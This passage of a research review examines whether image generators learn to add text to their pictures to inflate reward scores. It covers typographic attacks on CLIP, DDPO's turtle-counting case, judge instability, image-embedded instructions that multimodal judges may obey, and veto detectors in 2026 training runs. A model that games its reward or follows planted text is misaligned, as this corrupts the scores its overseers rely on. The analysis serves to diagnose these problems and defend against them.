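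The last column in the table is for a mixture of visual changes without added text, such as mirroring, rotation, altered colours and film grain.

| Judge | Stability with added text | Stability with visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.933 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.908 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.904 | 0.887 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.903 | 0.842 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.891 | 0.820 |
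| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.767 | 0.739 |

Added text disturbed the grades less than the visual changes did in 27 of the 30 configurations, which include four models tested both with and without extended reasoning. However, the visual changes were severe. Each image received eight or more in succession, and turning a chart upside down could make an answer harder to check.

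Extended reasoning made all four models tested with and without it slightly more stable against added text, by at most 0.027. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B was clearly more stable than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while GPT-5.1 was barely more stable than GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's stability is consistent with its small response to the prompt overlay in FRAME.

These numbers don't measure whether writing on a generated image inflates its score. A judge that raised every grade by one point could have the same stability as a judge that raised half the grades and lowered the other half, but only the first would inflate scores. MM-JudgeBias also adds a different kind of text from FRAME. Its text repeats the question, which gives the judge no particular reason to think better of the answer, whereas FRAME's text describes what the picture should show, so a judge could mistake it for evidence of success.

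Some of the instability may come from random variation between runs rather than from the text. Lee and colleagues ran each judge three times and report an average variance between runs of 0.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. If that is in squared grade points and the variation roughly follows a bell curve, two grades for the same answer would differ by about 0.9 points on average. Gemini's stability of 0.933 corresponds to an average change of at most 0.6 points, so its grades may have changed no more than they would have if it had graded the same answers again. This calculation is rough, because the grades are whole numbers and averaging over several runs would reduce the variation. LLaVA-Critic-7B has a reported variance between runs of 0.0, so its stability of 0.864 is much more likely to reflect a real response to the edit.

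### How much do judges change their answers anyway?

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, September 2026) gives a better idea of how easily irrelevant material changes a judge's answers. Thirteen judges were given 200 sentences, each containing a phrase that can be figurative or literal, such as "kicked the bucket", and had to choose one of four labels for how the sentence used the phrase. Each judge labelled every sentence with a picture of the correct meaning, with a picture of the wrong one, and without a picture. The judges were told to ignore the picture.

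| Judge | Labels changed by a matching picture | By a misleading picture | By deleting the instruction to ignore the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2% | 39.6% | 29.3% |
| Average of all thirteen | 20.5% | 19.4% | 11.6% |

Matching pictures changed as many labels as misleading ones. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were towards the misleading picture's meaning. Agreement with the human annotators stayed at about 54–55% in all three conditions, because changes that made a judge wrong were balanced by changes that made it right.

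The pictures changed many individual answers but didn't push them in any consistent direction. The same kind of disturbance could produce a low stability score in MM-JudgeBias or a scatter of small rises and falls in FRAME. It wouldn't explain why the prompt overlay raised the average all 40 times, or why it scored higher than an unrelated label almost every time. Random changes can do harm even without shifting an average, because they can decide which of two similar images wins.

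The comparison is limited because the judges were classifying sentences, and the irrelevant material was a picture rather than writing inside one. Omar and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so their results may overstate how much the models would vary with reasoning on.

### Can newer judges see what is missing?

A judge can discount a written prompt only if it notices that the picture doesn't match it. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (*Seeing Isn't Believing*, 2026) tested that ability in Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. They generated images from 750 prompts and edited in errors, such as a blue car where the prompt asked for a red one, a cup under the table instead of on it, or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked that each edit was an error that should lower the grade.

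When the judges graded one image at a time, they often gave the faulty version the same grade as the original. In some settings, they missed more than half of the errors. They did better when they saw both images and had to choose between them, but still made mistakes. More reasoning didn't consistently help, and sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation without lowering the grade.

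Part of the problem is the scale, because a judge that gives whole numbers may detect a small error and still give the image an 8. But a judge that misses a wrong colour or position has no visual evidence to contradict a sentence on the image that states the correct one. These judges are far more capable than the ones in FRAME and can presumably read an overlay easily, so the earlier concern that judges read text well but check images incompletely still applies. The text errors in this study are faults in writing that the prompt requested, such as a misspelled shop sign, so they don't measure the effect of a prompt overlay.

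### What if the text gives the judge an order?

Command text is writing in the image that gives the judge instructions about grading. CLIP can't follow instructions, because CLIPScore only compares the image's vector with the prompt's. Command text would probably lower the score, because it is unrelated to the prompt.

A multimodal judge contains a language model trained to follow instructions. The same network processes the image and the evaluator's words to produce the grade, so the judge might follow writing in the image as an instruction instead of only assessing it. The prompt overlay in FRAME already resembles an instruction, since many of the prompts begin with "Create an image of", but these prompts tell a generator what to make and don't ask for a higher grade.

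General-purpose assistants sometimes treat writing in an image as a request from the user. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL answered questions that appeared only in the picture. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 tended to describe the picture instead, unless they also received a separate instruction to answer. So a model that can read an instruction won't necessarily follow it.

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tests whether a suggested rating written in an image changes a model's score for the image's visual appeal. It includes both low and high ratings, so if scores moved toward the suggestion in both directions, the presence of text alone couldn't explain the change. Because the task is to rate visual appeal, the study doesn't measure whether instructions written in an image can make a judge overlook a mismatch between the image and its prompt.

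## Do generators learn to write in order to score?

Image generators can learn to write words in their pictures to raise their scores, but researchers have documented few cases. Many of the examples come from early methods that adjusted a picture directly to raise its CLIP score. One such method, VQGAN+CLIP, uses a generator called VQGAN, which builds a picture from a set of codes. The method starts with random codes and repeatedly changes them to increase the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the prompt.

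Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, used this method to make 1,000 pictures from real English words and 1,000 from nonsense strings. Their examples for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police" show both the idea behind each word and its letters. When they calculated the score from a version of CLIP's vectors that they had trained to ignore spelling, the pictures still showed the idea but no longer the letters.

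In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) used VQGAN+CLIP to generate pictures for "peas", "corn" and "flower", and the pictures contained those words. They then inserted a learned vector, designed as a defence against typographic attacks, before the word in the prompt, and left the generator and CLIP's image encoder unchanged. The new pictures still showed the right things but contained nonsense strings instead of the prompt's word. Since only the target of the score had changed, optimising for the score must have produced the word in the first pictures. Azuma and Matsui print only sample pictures, so their result doesn't show how often either kind of writing appeared.

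### How does following the score lead to letters?

Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, used a similar method to make drawings out of coloured curves, which makes the process easier to follow:

1. A program scatters curves at random over a white background.
2. It turns the curves into pixels, makes several copies of the picture, and crops and tilts each copy at random.
3. CLIP converts the copies into vectors, and the program adds up their cosine similarities with the prompt.
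4. The program calculates how a small change in each curve's position, thickness and colour would affect the total, and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that raises it.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, 250 times in the paper's comparisons.

For one copy of the picture, the adjustment in step 4 is:

θ ← θ + η × (c · ∂v/∂θ)

Here θ is one setting of one curve, η is the step size, and c and v are the two vectors from the CLIPScore formula, scaled to length 1. The term in brackets is the rate at which the cosine rises as θ increases. Nothing in it depends on whether the curve is part of an object or a letter.

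Suppose the prompt is "peas". Making a green shape slightly rounder raises the cosine by 0.001, and an equally small change that makes a nearby line look more like a "p" raises it by 0.002 (both numbers are invented). The program makes both changes, but changes the line twice as much. After many steps, the picture contains both peas and the word "peas".

CLIP's image encoder responds to both the letters in a written word and the word's meaning, so either can influence the score. When Materzyńska and colleagues showed it pictures of nonsense strings on a plain background, it identified the right string among 20,000 about 62% of the time. It must therefore recognise letters even when they don't form a known word, so a half-finished word may already raise the score. They also used the image encoder alone to match photographs of places with pictures of written place names. It matched 15.6% of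 the photographs to the right name among 365, compared with about 0.3% expected from guessing. Writing "playground" in a picture therefore moves its vector some way towards those of real playgrounds.

CLIPDraw's drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" had letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, and its drawing for "Hashtag" contained the word many times. The random crops may have encouraged the repetition, because a word scattered over the whole picture appears in more of the crops than a word in one corner. When Frans and colleagues subtracted part of the drawing's similarity to "Words and text" from the score, the hashtag drawing contained fewer words and more faces. They chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour, and they report that such negative prompts often had little effect.

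Writing was only one way to get a high score. Without the random crops and tilts, the program made drawings that scored well but looked like nonsense to people.

### What happened in the turtle experiment?

The programs above can start writing from nothing because CLIP's gradient shows which strokes to change. In the turtle experiment, the generator got only a score for each finished picture, so training could reinforce only what the generator happened to produce.

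Black and colleagues began with Stable Diffusion v1.4, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, 50 in their experiments. Their method, DDPO, treats each step as a decision. If the finished picture scores well, DDPO makes all the decisions that led to it more likely:

update ∝ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt) × A

Here xₜ is the picture at step t, and the advantage A is the normalised score. Every step gets the same A, so the turtles, the water and the lettering in a picture all get equal credit. Over many pictures, the credit for irrelevant features tends to cancel out, and features that consistently go with high scores become more common.

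To measure how well a picture matched its prompt, Black and colleagues asked LLaVA a question such as "what is happening in this image?" and compared its answer with the prompt. They used the recall version of BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. Leaving out some optional weighting, the formula is:

reward = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(pᵢ, dⱼ)

The prompt has m words, pᵢ is one of them, and dⱼ is a word in LLaVA's description. Each prompt word is paired with the most similar word in the description, and the reward is the average of those similarities.

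In the main experiment, the prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, as in "a dolphin riding a bike", and the pictures came to match them much better. The counting experiment appears only in an appendix on training that goes too far. Its prompts had the form "n animals", and the generator wrote text that loosely resembled the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. In the paper's example, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles.

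Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack on LLaVA, but it could work even if LLaVA counted correctly, because recall doesn't penalise extra words in the description. Suppose LLaVA describes a picture without writing as "eight turtles", and the similarity between "eight" and "six" is 0.8. The reward is (0.8 + 1.0)/2, or 0.9. If the picture includes lettering and LLaVA accurately answers "eight turtles under the words six turtles", the reward is 1.0. The paper doesn't include LLaVA's answers for the counting pictures or specify which question it answered, so it's unclear whether the lettering misled the model or the formula rewarded an accurate transcription.

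The paper also doesn't report how many pictures contained writing, when the writing first appeared in training, or how much it added to the reward. Black and colleagues could have measured its effect on the reward by painting over the letters and scoring the pictures again. They say they chose not to study over-optimisation, and for their other examples they picked, by eye, the last version of each generator before its pictures deteriorated. The case therefore shows that a generator can learn to write for a reward, but not how often this happens.

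### How does a rare accident become a habit?

Training methods in this family compare each picture's score with other scores for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a generator is asked for six turtles and makes eight pictures, all with the wrong number. Seven score 0.3, and the eighth, which happens to include the word "six", scores 0.7. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.132. The picture with the word gets an advantage of (0.7 − 0.35)/0.132, or about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4. Training makes the picture with the word more likely and the other seven slightly less likely.

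The size of the gap makes no difference in this example. If the picture with the word had scored 0.301 instead of 0.7, its advantage would still be +2.6, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap. When one picture in a group of G beats the rest and the others tie, its advantage is √(G − 1). In practice the other scores vary too, so a tiny rise can add little to the advantage.

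A simplified generator shows what happens next. Suppose that training can change only the log-odds of including the word, and that the word always raises the score by the same amount. If k of the eight pictures include it, one update raises the log-odds by:

η × √(k × (8 − k)) / 8

With a step size η of 1, a single picture with the word raises the log-odds by 0.33, and the share of such pictures rises from 1% to about 1.4%. This small change makes another such picture more likely.

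| Share of pictures with the word | Chance that a group of eight has pictures both with and without it | Average rise in log-odds per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.21 |

Starting at 1%, this generator needs about 40 groups to reach 10%, but only about seven more to reach 50%. Once every picture includes the word, all eight scores are equal and the updates stop. The word stays, because a picture without it would get a lower score.

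The number of groups in the example isn't a forecast, because real training changes millions of weights and DDPO strictly limits each update. DDPO also compares each score with a running mean and standard deviation for its prompt, rather than with a group of eight. An unusual picture can stand out even more against a longer record. If the record holds 32 scores, including the new one, the highest possible advantage is √31, or about 5.6.

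The misspellings are consistent with this explanation. When "sixx" scores as high as "six", optimizing for the score does not push the generator toward the correct spelling.

### When would this happen, and does better spelling matter?

At least three conditions must hold for a generator to learn to raise its score by writing. The generator must sometimes write the word without being rewarded for it, the scorer must give those images higher scores, and writing the word must be easier than drawing the content correctly. Recent generators spell much better than Stable Diffusion v1.4, which affects each condition differently.

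Reinforcement learning can reinforce writing in images only if the generator sometimes produces it. The generator doesn't have to write for every prompt, though, because training on some prompts affects its output for others. In the main DDPO experiment, the original generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues attribute its later success to training on the other prompts. Writing the number could presumably spread from prompts about cats to prompts about turtles in the same way, although they didn't test this.

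Generators that spell better don't necessarily add more unrequested text, since recent ones may follow prompts closely enough to leave it out. But developers now use reinforcement learning to teach generators to write. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) does this with a reward that marks particular words as defective, because rewards based only on text recognition can miss badly formed letters. This training gives a generator much more practice at writing, which could lead it to add text even when the prompt doesn't ask for any.

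At least one developer penalises unwanted text directly. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with four rewards, one of which covers text. If a prompt is labelled as one where the picture should contain no text, that reward penalises any visible writing. This should discourage the generator from adding words to raise its score, if the labels are right and the penalty outweighs what the words add to the other rewards.

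Good spelling probably makes the second condition easier to meet, because scorers that can read at all should find "six turtles" easier to read than "sixx ttutttas". Better judges may make it harder, since the prompt overlay raised GPT-4.1's grades far less than LLaVA-1.5-13B's. A small rise can still produce a large advantage if it is consistent. But if the judge gives whole-number grades, a small preference may leave every picture in the group with the same grade, and then there is no update.

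The third condition depends on two skills, and both have improved. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested many generators on 600 prompts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the images met each requirement. The table shows the percentage of requirements met for some of these generators. "Attributes" includes number, colour and size, and "logical reasoning" includes cause and contrast.

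| Generator | Requested text | Attributes | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.4 | 75.8 | 46.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32.2 | 67.8 | 30.9 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 94.0 | 83.8 |

SDXL, a successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4, met none of the text requirements, so writing correctly was harder for it than drawing. Seedream 4.0 scored 26 points higher on text than on pictures that required logical reasoning. For GPT-4o that gap was only about 5 points, and it scored higher on attributes than on text. A generator that can already draw six turtles gains little by writing "six", so the incentive to add text is likely to be strongest on prompts that remain hard to draw.

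These scores are only a rough guide, because a reward may accept badly spelled text, as the turtle case shows. The judge is itself a multimodal model, so text in the images could influence it. The scores also date from 2025.

### How often do generators write for a reward?

In most reported cases of reward hacking, the generator exploited something other than text. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that can both describe and generate images, in four separate runs. One run used the human preference scorer HPS, one used the object detector Grounding DINO, one used both, and one used a language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts (called ORM in the paper).

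HPS led to oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes with the requested object in the centre. In all four runs, the pictures often had distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged things, such as a human body with a bear's head. Scores usually rose for the quality that the reward measured and fell for other qualities. The HPS run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.

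The cases that Hong and colleagues describe don't include misleading text. This is only weak evidence that their scorers wouldn't reward such text, because their generator, Janus-Pro, may not have been able to write. Wang and colleagues gave two related models, Janus and Janus-Flow, a score of 0 for requested text.

*Pref-GRPO* is more informative, because its generator, FLUX.1-dev, met about a third of the text requirements before training. Wang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts, with groups of eight pictures. Training on HPSv2 again led to oversaturated pictures, and training on UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark ones, while the UnifiedReward score kept rising. They don't mention unrequested writing among the problems either. But they don't say they looked for it, and a few words in a small share of pictures would be easier to miss than a colour change in all of them.

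*AutoRubric-T2I* describes a different unwanted addition. When asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person and still got a high score. Black and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion with ImageReward on four prompts, including "four wolves in the park". The aesthetic score of the wolf pictures began to fall within 25,000 reward calculations, which they took as a sign of over-optimisation. They report no lettering in those pictures, even though the prompt asked for a specific number of wolves.

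In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), researchers rewarded a generator when text-recognition software could read the requested character, and the generator began to produce many small copies of the same letter. They then added a penalty based on the number of characters. The prompt had asked for text, though, so the generator was exploiting the recognition software rather than replacing a picture with words.

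DDPO's counting experiment is the only case in these papers where a trained generator wrote part of the prompt instead of drawing it. In another run, training the generator FLUX.2 on preference scores led to garbled text. None of these reports includes a count of pictures with unrequested writing, so they don't show how often it occurs. Running a text detector on pictures made before and after training, from prompts that don't ask for text, would be an easy way to measure this.

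### Did combining rewards help?

Combining rewards partly helped in both studies. Hong and colleagues found that HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier improvements than either alone, but the pictures were still oversaturated and distorted. Wang and colleagues added CLIP's score to HPSv2's, which raised FLUX.1-dev's overall result on their benchmark from 58.8 to 61.8, slightly above its 61.3 before training, but some oversaturation remained.

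A second reward can stop a trick only if the trick doesn't also raise that reward, or raises it by less than the trick loses in other ways. Writing text in the image could well raise both HPSv2's and CLIP's scores. An object detector might be a better second reward, but only if it doesn't detect the word "turtle" as a turtle.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on dividing by the standard deviation, which turns trivial differences between similar pictures into large advantages. In their alternative, a judge compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is its win rate. This raised the overall result to 69.5, and they report that it avoided the oversaturation and the dark style.

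Pairwise comparison would weaken the incentive to write without removing it. Suppose the judge prefers the picture with the word "six" to the other seven and ranks those seven without ties. The win rates then run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.327, so the picture with the word has an advantage of about +1.5 instead of +2.6, which is still the highest in the group. Pairwise comparison helps more if the judge treats the word as irrelevant when comparing two pictures.

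Hong and colleagues instead added a reward for pictures without visible faults, called ArtifactReward. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic faults and uses the probability of "no":

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

A program collected the model's mistakes, asked a language model to revise the wording of the question, and kept the versions that worked best. On the 202 pairs described earlier, ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 cases and tied in two, an accuracy of 80%, well above ImageReward's. The paper doesn't make clear whether the program used any of the same pairs to improve the question, which would make the 80% too high.

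Adding it to training made the pictures more realistic in all four runs. The figures below are for the smaller version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetic quality at 10%.

| Training reward | Realism: without → with ArtifactReward | Overall: without → with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 |
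| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 |

ArtifactReward might catch garbled letters, since they look like a fault, but it is less likely to catch a neatly printed "six". Hong and colleagues' example of the final question covers irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies that affect realism. It doesn't mention text, and it includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles, which could easily include a caption.

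## What happened when a 2026 image model was trained on preference scores?

People and automatic judges preferred the pictures the model made after training to those it made before, but some of the new pictures contained garbled writing that nobody had requested. Researchers at UCLA and Arena Intelligence, the company behind the Arena leaderboard, describe the experiment in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026). They mainly used FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model that Black Forest Labs released in 2025, and later repeated part of the experiment with Ideogram 4, which came out in 2026.

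### Which rewards did the researchers use?

In each round of training, the generator made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts. The prompts came from a set of 10,000 that users had typed into Arena. Up to three rewards applied to each picture.

One was a preference score, either from PickScore or from the scorer that Arena built from about 5 million votes. Arena reports that a version of its scorer trained on over 3 million votes beat HPSv3, PickScore and similar scorers by more than nine points on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which includes 1,000 expert choices between pictures generated from text.

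Another reward measured faithfulness to the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into about 18 yes/no questions, much as Ban and colleagues had done for their benchmark, and Qwen3.6-27B answered them during training. The remaining reward, for constraints, used a second checklist of things the picture should not contain. It applied only to prompts Gemini had classified as strict, meaning they left little room for additions. For example, a request for a country road in an Impressionist style isn't strict, so the generator could add flowers without losing points.

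The rewards have different scales. The researchers therefore converted each one into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the batch, and added the results:

R = z(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g × z(constraints)

Here g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. The picture's advantage depends on how its total compares with those of the other pictures for the same prompt:

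A = (R − average R for that prompt) / standard deviation of R across the batch

The researchers limit the advantage to between −5 and 5. They also divide by the spread across all 1,152 pictures in the batch, so a tiny lead produces only a small advantage, unlike in the previous section's example, where dividing by the spread within one group made it large.

### What did the audit find?

The researchers trained a model with these three rewards, then audited 205 failures of the best version and found two recurring faults. First, the generator added garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin when the prompt didn't ask for any writing. Second, its pictures became more like photographs. When a prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, the original model kept the style, but the trained model produced something much closer to a photo.

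The paper doesn't report how many of the 205 failures had each fault. It also doesn't report how often the original model made the same mistakes, so the audit identifies a problem but can't show how much training increased it.

The design of the two checklists helps explain why the text appeared even though both were already active. The instructions for writing the faithfulness questions ruled out asking about anything the prompt didn't mention or imply, so gibberish on a napkin couldn't lose the picture a point unless it hid or spoiled something the prompt had requested.

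The constraint checklist was better suited to catching unrequested text. For every strict prompt, it included a general question about prominent objects, scenery or decorative details that nobody had requested. But the question didn't mention writing, and a judge could reasonably decide that small letters on a napkin weren't prominent. Also, only 3,140 of the 10,000 prompts were strict. For the other 69%, neither checklist directly penalised unrequested text, so any penalty had to come from the preference scorer.

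### How does the veto work?

The researchers added two detectors that query Qwen3.6-27B. The text detector checks every picture for garbled, misspelled or meaningless writing, and for text accidentally repeated many times. The photo detector runs only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style, and compares the picture with one the original model made from the same prompt.

If either detector finds a fault, it can cancel the picture's preference reward:

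z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward before the check, z′ is the reward after it, and v is 1 if an applicable detector fires and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the text detector finds gibberish in a picture with a preference reward z of +1.2. The penalty is max(z, 0), or 1.2, so the new reward is 0. If the original reward was −0.5, the penalty is 0 and the reward stays at −0.5. Setting every flagged reward to zero would instead raise the reward of a picture that the preference scorer had scored below zero.

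The veto cancels a flagged picture's positive preference reward but adds no penalty. In the first case, the flagged picture's preference reward becomes 0, which is still higher than that of a clean picture with −0.3. The flagged picture also keeps its faithfulness reward. A generator could therefore still learn from a picture with garbled text, but the picture's high preference score would no longer add to its reward.

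A bonus for passing the detectors, though a more obvious solution than the veto, would reward the generator even when it left out the requested text. If the prompt asks for a shop sign that reads "Six Turtles", a blank sign contains no garbled text and earns the bonus, which could outweigh the faithfulness points lost for the missing words. The veto gives a blank sign no extra reward, although leaving it blank can still be safer than attempting words that the detector might flag.

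Converting the bonus into a z-score could also make false alarms very damaging. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of pictures pass and get a bonus of 1, while 5% fail and get 0. The standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.22, so a picture that passes gets +0.23 after conversion. A picture that fails, even by mistake, gets −4.4, which is enough to outweigh the other rewards in most cases. This calculation assumes that the researchers scaled the bonus like the other rewards.

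### Did the detectors improve the pictures?

The detectors hardly changed the overall result, but they seem to have improved the text in the pictures. To measure the overall result, the researchers generated pictures for 1,000 held-out prompts and compared each one with a picture from the original FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each pair twice, once in each order, using instructions from Hu and colleagues that cover prompt-matching, overall quality, and the spelling and legibility of any text. A picture scored 1 for winning both times, 0 for losing both times and ½ for a split decision.

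The researchers then repeated the comparisons with GPT-5.4. A win rate above 0.5 means that the judge preferred the trained model on average.

| Training method | Gemini: Arena scorer | Gemini: PickScore | GPT-5.4: Arena scorer | GPT-5.4: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| All three rewards, no detectors | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
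| All three rewards, with vetoes | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Average of the previous two models' weights | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |
| All three rewards, with a bonus for passing the detectors | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 |

Preference training alone did little good. The preference score kept rising, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. In Gemini's ratings, the pictures followed their prompts less closely than the original model's did. Combining several CLIP-based scorers didn't solve this. A recipe that used PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with extra training on object and text tests, had a win rate of only 0.290 when judged by Gemini and 0.396 when judged by GPT-5.4.

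The bonus did much worse than the veto with both scorers and both judges. With the Arena scorer and Gemini as the judge, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.499 to 0.553 for the bonus and 0.609 to 0.660 for the veto, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. But both versions used the text and photo detectors together. The paper reports no run with the text detector alone, so the bonus could have failed because of how it handled photographic styles.

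The difference between 0.642 without detectors and 0.635 with them is too small to interpret, but the two models won for somewhat different reasons. With detectors, clean text accounted for 9% of wins and faithfulness for 16%. Without detectors, those shares were 3% and 9%, and composition accounted for 65% of wins.

The trained model clearly lost, meaning in both orders, on 204 prompts without detectors and 234 with them. Combined with the win rates, these losses imply about 488 clear wins without detectors and 504 with them. If the clean-text percentages are shares of all clear wins, the number of wins based on clean text rose from about 15 to 45. That would be a useful improvement on roughly 30 prompts, but losses elsewhere offset it. "Clean text" could also mean better spelling of requested words, so the increase may not come entirely from removing unwanted writing.

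Averaging the two models' weights produced the highest win rate in all four columns. The researchers suggest that the models had complementary strengths, because only 92 of their clear losses were on the same prompts. The averaged model had a win rate of 0.560 on prompts where only the model without detectors had clearly lost, and 0.397 on prompts where only the model with detectors had clearly lost.

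Some of this benefit may come from averaging itself. Averaging two versions from the same training run with vetoes gave 0.644 with the Arena scorer, while averaging the two different models gave 0.660, and the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also don't report whether unwanted text returned in the averaged model, which would be worth checking because half of its changes to FLUX.2-dev came from the model trained without detectors.

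All of these results come from a single random seed. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Without a second run of each recipe, it's unclear whether the detectors made the two models complementary or whether two runs with the same rewards would have differed just as much.

The researchers also saved five versions during each run and reported the one that did best on these 1,000 prompts, which probably makes the win rates a little too high. They then tested the chosen versions on 791 other prompts, from Multimodal RewardBench 2. With Gemini as the judge, the models with and without detectors both scored 0.563, the averaged model scored 0.601, and the model with the bonus scored 0.467. The order therefore held on prompts that weren't used to choose the versions.

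### Did people prefer the trained models?

The researchers also entered some of the models in Arena, where users vote without knowing which model made which picture. The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133, the model trained without detectors scored 1,190, and the averaged model scored 1,202.

The gain of 69 points is easier to understand as an expected win rate. On the usual Elo scale, it is:

P(trained model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−69/400)) ≈ 0.60

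The 69-point gain means that users should prefer the averaged model to the original in about 60% of direct comparisons. The two scores have margins of error of 13 and 14 points, so the gain has a margin of about 19 points if their errors are independent. This is good evidence of an overall improvement, although the averaged model still scored far below the best models. An OpenAI model led Arena's June 2026 leaderboard with 1,385 points (Arena, 2026).

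The human votes don't show what the detectors contributed. The model trained with vetoes wasn't entered by itself, and the averaged model's 12-point lead over the model without detectors is smaller than the margin of error on its own score. The published scores also don't separate pictures with unwanted text from the rest. They come from the same platform as the votes that trained the Arena scorer, so they measure success with that platform's audience and may not apply to others.

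### Why was Ideogram 4 different?

The researchers trained Ideogram 4 with the same three rewards and saw no clear reward hacking, so they didn't add detectors. The version trained with the Arena scorer had a win rate of 0.553 with Gemini and 0.623 with GPT-5.4. The version trained with PickScore had win rates of 0.537 and 0.525. The Arena version scored 1,224 on the leaderboard, compared with 1,204 for the original model.

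The training setup for Ideogram 4 differed from the one for FLUX.2-dev. Training had damaged Ideogram 4's lettering, so the researchers added a reward for correctly rendering requested text. They also used half the learning rate and a penalty ten times as strong for moving away from the original model. Any of these changes, or Ideogram 4's own skill at lettering, could have limited unwanted text.

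A poor reward still harmed Ideogram 4, though the damage took a different form. With Gemini as the judge, runs that left out the two checklists and used only a preference score and the lettering reward had win rates of 0.266 for the Arena scorer and 0.334 for PickScore.

### Was the garbled text a typographic attack?

The strings from FLUX.2-dev probably didn't raise the preference score through their meaning, because random letters on a napkin don't name anything in the prompt. In DDPO's counting experiment, by contrast, "sixx ttutttas" was close enough to "six turtles" for its meaning to matter. The FLUX.2-dev strings may have raised the score through their appearance, or they may have had no effect on it and appeared alongside another change that did raise it.

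As with DDPO, the researchers could test this by painting over the strings. If the score fell more than it did when they painted over a similar area without text, the scorer would probably be rewarding the lettering. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so the audit doesn't show that text inflated the scores.

There is clearer evidence that generators can learn to write words from the prompt into pictures without being asked, but not that they do so to raise a preference score. In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in pictures made from prompts that neither requested nor forbade text. The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced 21 pictures with a word from the prompt. A model trained to combine the skills of three specialist models produced 218. One specialist had learned to compose objects, another to render text and the third to get high PickScores.

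This is close to the keyword overlay described earlier, except that the generator adds the word itself. But the combined model learned by imitating the specialists, so it could have learned to add text from the one that renders text and then done so on the wrong prompts. The rise from 21 to 218 doesn't show which specialist was responsible, or whether the words increased the PickScore. It does support the earlier concern that training a generator to write requested text can lead it to add text that the prompt didn't request. Wang and colleagues reduced the count to 94 by using a different method to train on the same specialists, and to 84 with a variant of that method.

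### What else could explain the gibberish?

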